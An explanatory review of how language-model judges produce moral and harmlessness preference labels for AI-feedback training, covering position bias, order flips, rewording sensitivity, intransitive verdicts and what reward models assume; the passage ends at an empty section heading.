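# Inconsistent and Intransitive Moral Labels from Language-Model Judges

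## How does a language model produce a moral label, and when is the label inconsistent?

A language-model judge is a language model asked to choose the better of two options or to judge a single one. Developers of AI assistants use such judges in place of paid human raters. The judge compares two candidate answers, and the developers store its verdict, called an AI-feedback label, as training data. Some of these comparisons are moral, such as deciding which answer does less harm, which is more honest, or which of two acts is worse. Developers may also give the judge a constitution, a written set of principles to apply in comparing answers.

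The label is supposed to reflect the two answers being compared, but a judge's verdict can also depend on which answer came first, how the question was worded, or whether the judge wrote one of the answers itself. With three options, a judge sometimes prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking fits its verdicts.

### From a prompt to a trained model

The method goes back to *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained it on the rewrites. The labels come in at the next stage.

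A label starts with a prompt that a person or another model wrote to provoke a bad answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant produces two answers. A separate model, the judge, receives the conversation, one principle from the constitution, and the two answers marked (A) and (B). Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one of them, the judge should choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

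A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers could read off the probabilities of (A) and (B) without having the judge write out a verdict. They could then rescale the two probabilities to sum to one. If the results are 0.70 and 0.30, those two numbers are the label. Researchers call this a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels, and they suspect this is because the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with a 70% probability turn out to be right about 70% of the time. But calibration is measured over many comparisons, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.70 on any one pair comes from the answers and how much from the layout of the page.

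If the judge reasons step by step before it answers, the reasoning usually commits to one option, which pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues found that an assistant trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses, and they got better behaviour by clamping the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. Clamping makes a label less extreme but doesn't change which answer it favours. If a judge gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.98, the clamped label still favours that answer, at 0.60.

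A single label has very little effect by itself. Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 harmlessness labels, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and fitted a reward model, which they call a preference model, to both sets. A reward model takes a single answer and returns a score. In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The judge takes no part in this step, so its labels affect the assistant only through the reward model's scores.

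Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tried a similar pipeline at Google but added a step to counter position bias, a judge's tendency to favor the option shown first, or the one shown last, regardless of its content. They found this bias in their judges, and more of it in the smaller ones. They therefore queried the judge twice for every pair, reversed the order the second time, and averaged the two results into a label such as 0.6 and 0.4. They also tested a variant with no reward model, in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training and the rating serves as the reward. That variant doesn't compare pairs, so there is no order to reverse. The comparisons in both papers concern harmlessness, helpfulness and (in Lee's case) summaries, and neither team trained on labels for moral dilemmas.

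Laboratories still use AI feedback and constitutions in 2026, but within more elaborate training processes. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said that Claude itself uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. Human workers also still supply preference selections, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a small research model on moral dilemmas and had the model judge its own arguments to produce the reward.

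Some evidence also suggests that the final scores from such a pipeline can be poor guides in ethical cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted training examples in which an AI facing an ethical dilemma behaves well. Filtering candidate examples by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked worse than filtering them with a prompted judge. The researchers think the preference model at the time was badly calibrated about good behaviour in that setting, but they did not trace the problem to particular labels.

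### Five tests of a settled judgment

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, proposes that a settled judgment should stay coherent across paired phrasings of the same question. The same idea applies to five tests, and a judge with a settled view of a pair should pass them all.

The easiest consistency test is to repeat the same prompt, which should produce the same verdict. Language models normally pick their words at random according to their probabilities, so a judge that gives answer A a probability of 0.70 will contradict itself in 42% of pairs of draws (2 × 0.70 × 0.30). Reading the probability directly, as Bai and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Many judgments are more consistent than this example. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which used both moral and arithmetic questions, models gave the same answer in all 33 draws for 82.7% of question-model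 pairs, even though 12 of the draws showed the options in reverse order.

The next test swaps the order of the two answers. A judge that prefers the first answer should still prefer it when it appears second. If the judge's preference changes with the order, the result is an order flip. This is a clean test because the order of the answers has no bearing on which is morally better.

Inconsistency is harder to identify when the wording changes, because somebody has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. In Huang's example, a judge that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests a wider range of changes, keeping a moral conflict fixed while varying how the story is told and how the model must answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which extends concerns about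 human preference data to constitutions, gives "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as logically equivalent principles that may receive different levels of agreement. But they may not be equivalent, since an assistant that keeps quiet about an unwelcome truth may deceive nobody and still fall short of honesty. A judge that treated the two principles differently might therefore be responding to a difference in meaning.

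A fourth test is whether a judge treats two equally good texts equally, whoever wrote them. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) did not expect it to matter much for AI feedback, because both answers in a pair come from the same model. That was true of the pipeline in *Constitutional AI*, but it is not true when a developer compares answers from different models, or compares an answer with a rewrite that the judge produced.

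The last test needs at least three options. Transitivity means that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. A set of verdicts that breaks this rule is a cycle. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give the example of a model that helps to select a military target. Striking target A would force civilians to watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and gives a respectable moral reason for each verdict. Each verdict would look fine on its own, but no ranking of the three targets by wrongness fits all three verdicts, so the model cannot have been choosing the least wrong target on a single scale.

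### Separating a preference from an order effect

The swap test allows some simple arithmetic. Suppose the judge favours A with probability 0.70 when A comes first and with probability 0.40 when A comes second. Huang's formulas split these two numbers into a stance, which is the judge's preference with the order cancelled out, and an order effect:

- stance = 0.70 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.10
- order effect = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

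Both quantities run from −1 to +1. A positive stance favours A, and a positive order effect favours whichever option comes first. Here the stance slightly favours A, and the order effect favours the first option three times as strongly.

We can derive the formulas by first doubling each probability and subtracting one, so that −1 means certainty for B and +1 means certainty for A. The 0.70 becomes 0.40 and the 0.40 becomes −0.20. The judge's stance, meaning its preference between the answers, contributes equally to both values. The order effect, the pull of the first position, raises the value when A comes first and lowers it when B does. Stance plus order effect is therefore 0.40, and stance minus order effect is −0.20, which gives a stance of 0.10 and an order effect of 0.30.

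A single query gives one equation with two unknowns, the stance and the order effect. A developer who asks once, with A first, and gets 0.70 learns only that the two add up to 0.40. Every row below fits that result.

| Probability of A when A comes first | Probability of A when A comes second | Stance | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
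| 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.60 |

The top row shows a judge with a real preference for A and no position bias, and the bottom row shows a judge that prefers B. Asking the same question a thousand more times with A first would give a more precise estimate of the 0.70 but would not distinguish these judges.

An order flip happens exactly when the order effect is larger in size than the stance, so a flip alone doesn't show how large the order effect is. A judge at 0.52 in one order and 0.49 in the other flips, but its order effect is only 0.03. This pair is a near-tie, meaning the judge has little or no preference between the two options. A judge at 0.95 and 0.60 does not flip, although its order effect of 0.35 is larger than the one in the worked example. A low flip rate may therefore mean that a judge has little position bias or that its test contained few near-ties.

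The same split works on graded verdicts. *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a study of general answer grading, scored verdicts from +2 (the first-placed answer is much better) to −2 and compared candidate answers with a fixed reference answer in both orders. With DeepSeek as judge, the average preference was −0.52, in favour of the reference answer, and the average position effect was −0.33, in favour of the second slot. The method assumes that preference and position effects add up, which is less plausible near the ends of the scale, where a verdict has little room to become more extreme.

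### What the reward model assumes

A reward model has to turn thousands of pairwise labels into one score per answer. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every option a single score s and lets the difference between two scores set the probability of choosing one over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, and a gap of 0.85 in A's favour gives 0.70. Saito and colleagues write the usual training objective for reward models in this form. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that won their comparisons score higher than the ones that lost. Lee and colleagues fit the same kind of curve to soft labels.

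An order effect changes the gap that the reward model is trained to produce, even when the answers stay the same. In the worked example, if the developer happens to show A first, the label is 0.70 and the target is a gap of 0.85 in A's favour. If B goes first, the label is 0.40 and the target is a gap of 0.41 in B's favour. Averaging the two labels gives 0.55, for a target gap of 0.20 in A's favour.

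Averaging probabilities also has a small flaw. *DIAL* (2026) models a judge's preference as a score difference plus a separate term for order, and proves that under this model plain averaging shrinks preferences toward 0.50 whenever there is an order effect. Averaging the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B) recovers the score difference exactly. If the probability of A is 0.70 in one order and 0.40 in the other, averaging the log-odds gives 0.555 rather than 0.550. For 0.99 and 0.40, it gives 0.89 rather than 0.70. The choice of method changes the strength of the label but not which option ranks higher.

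The Bradley-Terry model also makes the more basic assumption that an ordering exists. It gives each item a numerical score, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, even if the judge preferred C to A. If the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.70 and B to C with probability 0.70, the gaps between the scores add up, and the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.84. Wasson and colleagues state that numbers can represent a set of verdicts that covers every pair and is transitive, but not one that contains a cycle. Fitting the model to a cycle still returns scores, but no set of scores can match all of the verdicts.

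### Noise, bias and validity

Inconsistent verdicts can come from random noise or systematic bias. Noise shifts verdicts in different directions from one draw to the next, so averaging over many draws reduces it. Bias shifts them in the same direction every time, so averaging gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

The effect of a judge's position bias on a dataset depends on how the developer orders the answers in each pair. If the developer asks about each pair once and randomly chooses which answer goes first, a bias toward the first answer affects good and bad answers equally. The reward model isn't given the order, so the bias adds noise to its training labels without favouring any kind of answer. But if the developer's code always puts the rewritten version of an answer second, the bias consistently penalises rewritten answers, and the reward model can learn that penalty.

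*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the standard social-science distinction between random error, which reduces reliability, and systematic error, which reduces validity. Position bias relates to both because it is systematic but shows up as inconsistency when swapping the order of the answers reverses its effect. Other biases remain after the swap. Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers in both orders, counted contradictory verdicts as draws, and still found a strong preference for longer answers. On a separate set of conversations that people had rated for helpfulness, GPT-4 tended to agree with the raters when they preferred the longer response and disagree when they preferred the shorter one.

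Consistency and validity therefore need separate names. Consistency is agreement among a judge's own verdicts, while validity is whether those verdicts track what matters morally. A judge that always picks the longer text would pass all five tests. Its verdicts would be the same on every repetition, would not depend on order, wording or authorship, and would never form a cycle, because "longer than" is transitive. They would still not be valid, because they depend only on length.

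De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a milder version of this on moral material. After training on its own judgments of argument quality, their model reversed its answer on 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas when the options swapped places, down from 14.3%. Its moral sycophancy, measured as how often it sided with the narrator in both tellings when each side of a dispute told the story, barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The model was small, and matching a fable to its moral arguably tests reading as much as moral judgment, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the model's moral judgment got worse. The results better support the more modest claim that the training more than halved the reversals without measurably improving moral judgment.

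When forced choices have one right answer, inconsistency limits validity. If a judge reverses its verdict on a pair, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong, so if 30% of pairs flip, at most 85% of the individual verdicts can be right. A judge that never flips may still be wrong every time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a judge's reliability and validity place no bound on each other, which may hold for that paper's own measures but does not hold for these forced choices. The limit is a good enough reason to check a judge's agreement with itself before comparing it with people, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does.

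The limit assumes that there is a right answer, and what makes a moral label right depends on what the label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that human annotators might have. They may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact or about what the community believes, or have authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how the system should behave. The last role is hard to transfer to a language model, which doesn't represent anyone. A judge that applies a constitution fits the first role best, so its label is valid if the people who wrote the constitution would have made the same choice between the same two answers. Comparing the judge with those people cannot show whether their choice would be morally right.

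## How often does the verdict change when the options swap places?

Lee and colleagues made an early measurement of order flips in AI feedback, using three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model as judges. They showed each judge two summaries of the same Reddit post, then showed the pair again in reverse order. An order flip occurred when the judge picked the same position both times. This happened on 18% of pairs for the largest model, 21% for the middle one and 56% for the smallest.

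The models also favored different positions. When a model picked the same position in both orders, the largest model picked the first 94% of the time, while the two smaller models picked the second 91% and 99% of the time. The researchers had kept only pairs on which a human rater preferred one summary with high confidence, yet even the best judge changed its verdict on almost a fifth of them when the order was swapped.

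Some flips are only noise, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judges favour related models, separates noise from position bias by comparing two extreme judges:

- A judge with no position bias picks its preferred answer with probability p each time. It contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%.
- A judge that ignores the answers picks the first position with probability q each time. It contradicts itself with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%.

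The study estimates that one judge, a Gemma model, follows the first position in about 88% of its choices, which implies a flip rate of 79%. Its Llama and Qwen judges flip less than half the time, and at that level the flip rate alone can't distinguish noise from a mild bias. The smallest PaLM 2 model flips 56% of the time, which is more than the 50% that noise alone could produce. The other two PaLM 2 models flip less than 50% of the time, but when a judge picks the same position in both orders, noise would favor first and second about equally, far from a split of 94 to 6.

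### Newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured flip rates for 16 judges, including several models from early 2026. The median judge flipped on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of answers to general chat questions, and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these rates may not hold for judges that reason before they answer.

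Other recent studies of general answer grading report higher rates. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertising, found that eight judges changed their verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge did so 24.4% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. In *mimeo* (2026), Grok 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders on 60% to 93% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question.

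Part of this spread comes from how changes are counted. If a judge can call a tie, a move from "tie" to "A is better" also counts as a change, and the agreement expected by chance is no longer 50%. It depends on how often the judge calls ties, as *mimeo* points out.

Larger models are often steadier, but not reliably so. Norman and colleagues also measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fits the PaLM 2 pattern. But it was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and only 1.3 for GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen 3 8B had the largest gap of the 21 judges, at 19.2 points, yet it gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers reran the same prompts. A developer who tested only repetition would have rated it among the best.

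A judge with little average pull toward either position can still change many verdicts when the options swap places, because flips toward the first position can cancel flips toward the second. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. One of them, Qwen3-32B, had almost no net pull, yet 32% of its verdicts changed with the order. It chose the first answer both times on 4.9% of comparisons and the second answer both times on 5.7%, and the remaining changes were moves into or out of a tie. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five answers at a time, and the answer in each position came first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to an even 20%. Many individual rankings could still have changed with the order.

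### Moral dilemmas

The most detailed evidence on moral questions concerns self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine experiment, researchers asked the public whom a car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024) gave language models similar scenarios and reported that most of them, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran the experiment and concluded that such findings about models' moral preferences are unreliable.

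They first reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2 7B on 50,000 pairs of scenarios. Then they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". When the model gave a valid answer, it almost always chose (B), and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

This was odd, because a model that always picks the second option should show no moral preferences in a balanced experiment. But the experiment was not balanced. Among the scenarios that set pets against humans, the pets survived in Case 1 in 6,278 pairs and the humans in only 2,039. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer pets to people three times out of four, and one that always picked the second option would seem to prefer people. The scenarios that varied age, gender, fitness, social status and the number of lives were similarly unbalanced.

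Oh and Demberg then generated balanced scenarios and tested four open models on them with 16 versions of the prompt, requiring one-word answers. The table shows how often the models' answers differed from their answers to the original prompt under three of the variations.

| Model | Scenarios swapped | Labels changed to (A) and (B) | "Case 2" printed before "Case 1", scenarios left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
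| Llama 2 7B | 51.7% | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1% | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3% | 19.8% | 36.7% |

Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer under all 16 versions for 12.6% of the pairs, and none of the other models exceeded 1.3%. Position bias explains only part of this inconsistency. The researchers sampled answers with some randomness, and adding a separator between the instruction and the scenarios changed about 11% of the 70B model's answers. Swapping the scenarios raised that figure by roughly eight percentage points.

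The Mistral row seems to reflect a bias toward a position on the page, though Oh and Demberg interpret it as a bias toward a label. If Mistral were biased toward the label "Case 1", its choice would have switched when that label moved to the other scenario, but this happened only 10% of the time. Its choice did switch when the scenarios themselves changed places.

The flip rate also depends heavily on which feature differs between the options. For each feature, the researchers took about 1,000 pairs that differed in that feature alone. They counted a flip unless the model gave the same answer to the original prompt and to two swapped versions, one with each set of labels. Random answers would produce a flip 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B flipped on 4.3% of the pairs that set humans against pets, 16.2% of those that set more lives against fewer, and 38.7% of those about social status. For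 age, gender and fitness, it flipped on 72.5%, 76.4% and 78.2%, close to the rate for random answers.

These results cast serious doubt on the earlier claims about fitness, gender and age, at least for this model, but its preference for humans over pets persists when the options are swapped. Oh and Demberg go further and say that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas, which seems too strong. A judge with no preference between killing a man and killing a woman is arguably right, and a prompt that demands one word gives it no way to express that it has no preference.

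These are old and mostly small models, and the evidence on newer ones is less complete. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5 mini, which leaned toward the last-listed option by up to 23.3 percentage points on yes-or-no questions and toward the first-listed by up to 15.8 when it restated its view openly. Yes-or-no questions can also bias a judge toward a particular answer word, an effect Huang separates from position bias. To guard against order effects, Wasson and colleagues asked for every moral comparison in both orders.

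### Breaking a tie or overturning a preference

A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first may have no preference and be using position to break the tie, in which case either label is as good as the other. Or it may prefer one of the answers, but less strongly than it favors the first position. Then half the time the order overrides its preference, and it picks the answer it would otherwise rate lower.

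The swap test can't tell these apart, so Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, add a second stage. It uses the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at temperature 1 it draws answers according to their probabilities. The test runs as follows:

1. Ask for the comparison in both orders at temperature 0. If the judge picks the same option both times, its preference is robust.
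2. If the choice flips, ask many times at temperature 1, with each order used equally often.
3. If one option wins clearly more than half of these draws, the judge has a fragile preference for it, meaning a real one that position can override. If the draws split about evenly, the judge is indifferent.

Their worked example shows why randomness helps. A model scores option a at 5.0 and option b at 5.1, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0 the first option always wins, since 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5.0, so the verdict flips with the order and completely hides the preference for b. Adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's score makes b win 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall. By Huang's formulas, the stance is 0.25 in favour of b and the order effect is 0.50.

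Yin and colleagues ran the full test on 12 pairs of wall colours for a child's room, using three models and four levels of quality. In eight of the 12, one colour won significantly more often at temperature 1, so the models had a preference in most of these pairs even though their choice flipped with the order. With 100 draws per pair, such a test detects only preferences of roughly 60 to 40 or stronger. Résumés gave similar results. In one case, the models' choice depended on order at temperature 0 even though one résumé was 1.5 times as likely to win at temperature 1.

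The researchers deliberately picked colours of similar quality whose order mattered, so the finding that models chose by position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0 does not show how often flips happen elsewhere. The result of eight out of 12 is more informative, but it comes from a small set of close pairs. The method also assumes that temperature never reverses a preference. Still, the test is a real improvement on counting flips, and it suggests that hard labels taken at temperature 0 discard information a developer could have kept. A developer who reads the judge's probabilities directly, as Bai and colleagues did, can find a fragile preference without repeated sampling, provided the judge sees both orders.

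Position effects remained when Yin and colleagues added an explicit tie option. They also asked models to name equally good colours, and the models then showed a clear preference for one of them.

Their other main finding was that the favoured position depended on the quality of the options. The models favoured the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones. With three poor options, they favoured the second or the third, depending on the model. The quality level at which the preference switched also varied. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option in the top two of four quality levels for colours, but only in the top one for résumés.

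Other studies confirm that the same model can favor different positions, though not necessarily for this reason. GPT-4o-mini leaned toward the first answer in Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, but heavily toward the second in *BayesJudge* (2026), where the judges compared summaries. In that study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times on 794 of them and the first both times on one.

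These studies found the quality pattern with résumés and paint, and none of them tested it on moral comparisons, so extending it to harmlessness labels is a guess. It would matter there because developers write many of the prompts to provoke bad answers, and a judge will often face two poor ones. If the pattern carries over, the judge might lean toward the second answer on the worst prompts and toward the first on milder ones. A single position correction fitted to the whole dataset would then be wrong for both groups.

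### Do flips happen only on near-ties?

Mostly they do, at least on school texts. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small judges on reading passages that teachers had ranked by difficulty and on student essays that people had scored. For five of the six, the flip rate was between 22% and 43% on the quarter of pairs that people placed closest together, and between 3% and 16% on the quarter they placed furthest apart. (The sixth, Gemma 3 4B, flipped on about half of even the easy pairs.)

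They argue that flips on close pairs do little harm. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.1 means that the better text should win only 52% of the time, so a verdict for the other text is unsurprising and barely changes the fitted scores. With a gap of 3, the better text should win 95% of the time, and a reversal is strong evidence of a mistake. Their data support this. Gemma 3 4B reversed 78% of its verdicts on the reading passages but still produced a ranking about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which reversed 22%. Across judges and datasets, consistency on the far pairs strongly predicted ranking accuracy, while overall consistency did not reliably predict it.

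In a control experiment, Oh and Demberg had models choose between an option that killed people and one that killed nobody. Mistral 7B had changed its answer on 78% of the dilemmas after a swap, but here it chose correctly about 90% of the time in the original order and 92% in the reverse order.

But "near-tie" has to mean close for the judge, even if not for people. Lee and colleagues' raters were confident about the summaries they compared, and the judges still flipped. Judges also flip on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct however close the two seem.

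The difference between the two meanings matters most for contested moral questions. The public can be evenly split on an issue even though hardly anyone is undecided, as with abortion in many countries. A judge with a firm view on such an issue would pass the swap test and side with the same camp in every label. If the judge is close to indifferent, the order determines which camp gets the label. A low flip rate on contested questions is therefore not obviously better than a high one. If the order is random, an indifferent judge's labels will split about evenly across many similar pairs, which is a defensible outcome for a question without an agreed answer. If one camp's answer always comes first, the labels will consistently favor one side, even though nobody chose that side.

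Brocai and Becker's reassurance is also weaker here than for school texts. They wanted an overall ranking based on many comparisons of each text, so errors on close pairs could average out. In AI feedback, a pair of answers may get only one label, and the errors average out only if the reward model learns from enough similar pairs. A developer may also care about the close cases in their own right, since few people need a constitution to decide easy ones, such as whether killing nobody is better than killing three pedestrians.

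### Comparisons of harmlessness

Few studies have directly measured position bias in harmlessness judgments. Lee and colleagues published the size of their judges' position bias only for summaries. They also reported that many answers in their harmlessness task were equally safe and therefore hard for people to rank, which suggests a high share of near-ties.

Mikhailov and colleagues came closest to measuring this directly. They asked twelve judges which answer in each pair was less harmful, along with four other questions about quality. On the harm question, 64.2% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The judges picked the first answer both times on 14.3% of comparisons and the second both times on 1.9%. In the remaining comparisons, about a fifth, they called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. They favored the first answer slightly more on harm than on overall quality,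 and slightly less than on relevance, so harm doesn't seem to be a special case.

The human annotators, however, called 94.6% of these harm comparisons ties. The prompts were mostly everyday requests, the annotation rules excluded refusals, and usually neither answer was harmful. A judge that named a winner was typically reporting a difference that didn't exist, so it's not surprising that position influenced its choice. The result shows how judges behave when developers ask for a harm verdict on harmless pairs, which could easily happen in a large automated dataset. It is much weaker evidence about the comparison that matters most in harmlessness training, between an answer that helps with a dangerous request and one that declines. The judges also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 87% of their verdicts across all five questions, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 31%.

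There seems to be no published flip rate for judges that apply a constitution. A written principle might reduce flips by specifying what the judge should look for, or it might make little difference when both answers satisfy it equally well. Any laboratory that already shows its judge both orders has the data to find out.

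## How much do rewording and question form change the verdict?

Unlike swapping the order of two answers, rewording changes the sentences in the prompt and may also change their meaning. Developers can reword the case the judge reads, the question they ask about it (including any principle the judge must apply), or the answers being compared.

### Rewording the case

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) on 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe an everyday dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. For each post, the models blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or they withheld a verdict. Another model rewrote each post in 11 ways. The researchers counted how often a judge's verdict on a rewrite differed from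 the same judge's most common verdict in three runs on the original.

Deleting a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one changed 7.5% of verdicts. Adding a remark meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", changed 10.8%. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

Verdicts also varied when the same model judged the same post again. Three runs on each original post failed to agree for 3.9% of posts with GPT-4.1 and 13.4% with DeepSeek V3, with the other two models in between. The researchers conclude that small edits change verdicts no more often than this noise does. That comparison slightly overstates the noise, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one run has to differ from a majority. If a model's verdict on a post varies between two options, a fresh run will differ from the majority verdict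 between a third and two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. For these four models, that implies a flip rate of about 3% to 6% from noise alone, so small edits probably have a slight effect beyond noise. The point-of-view effect is much too large for noise to explain.

It is less clear that changing the point of view leaves the moral question unchanged. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them kept the core conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that these rewrites can subtly change who seems responsible, what people seem to have intended and how close the reader feels to them. A judge might also reasonably discount a first-person account because it comes from an interested party, whereas a third-person account reads like a neutral report.

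However, most of the effect appears even when the narrator doesn't change. One of the two point-of-view rewrites keeps the first-person narrator and removes only the forum's vocabulary, so that "Am I the asshole?" becomes "Am I at fault?". That version changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. But the two questions differ slightly in meaning. Someone who demands repayment of a small loan during a friend's bereavement may be within their rights, and so not at fault, and still be an asshole. The 24.3% is therefore best read as a loose upper bound on how inconsistent the models were.

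Flips were most common on posts where the original verdict blamed everyone or no one, while verdicts against the other party were much more stable. In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Replacing his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" led three of the four models to switch from blaming no one to blaming him. The defensive tone may be slight evidence about his character, but it is hardly evidence about whether he was wrong to mention the tea.

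Some changes to a case ought to change the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, had 22 models choose between keeping and breaking a moral rule, then altered the circumstances, for example by replacing anonymous hostages with the decision-maker's family. Most of the resulting shifts made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and people in a small survey moved in the same direction. Shifts of that size would look like failures in a robustness test, so size alone can't show that a judge has made a mistake. For some changes, such as adding terrified screams to a story that already described the suffering, it isn't clear whether a good judge should respond.

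*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on slanted retellings, with plain paraphrases as a control. On moral dilemmas, the paraphrases changed 12% to 14% of choices. Retellings that emphasised the values favouring the option the model had rejected changed 33% to 43%. Describing the consequences more vividly changed only slightly more choices than paraphrasing did.

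These retellings are supposed to preserve the facts, but at least one of the researchers' examples doesn't. "A post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which omits the harm. The retellings are also always slanted against the model's original choice. The experiment therefore measures how much a determined writer can change a small judge model's verdicts, and ordinary variation in wording should change them less.

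### Adding something irrelevant

Adding material that has nothing to do with the case is a cleaner test. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 "moral distractors", half of them short stories and half images. These were mildly pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or mildly unpleasant (a foul smell). In the main experiment, they put a story before each dilemma, joined the two with the word "Later", and averaged the results over both orders of the answers.

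In easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories cut the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would follow the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. But neutral and pleasant stories lowered it too. Across the models, the largest gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was only a little over 10 points, so most of Llama's drop seems to come from having any story at all.

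Tone mattered more when models judged other people's behaviour. Across 500 everyday acts, unpleasant stories made Qwen3 4B over 20 points more likely to call an act wrong, and the gap from neutral stories was more than 15 points. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant effect for these acts or for 250 Reddit disputes. Images had much weaker effects than stories on the two small models tested with images. The 30-point drop is therefore good evidence about one small model but weak evidence about the larger judges that a laboratory would probably use.

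### Rewording the question

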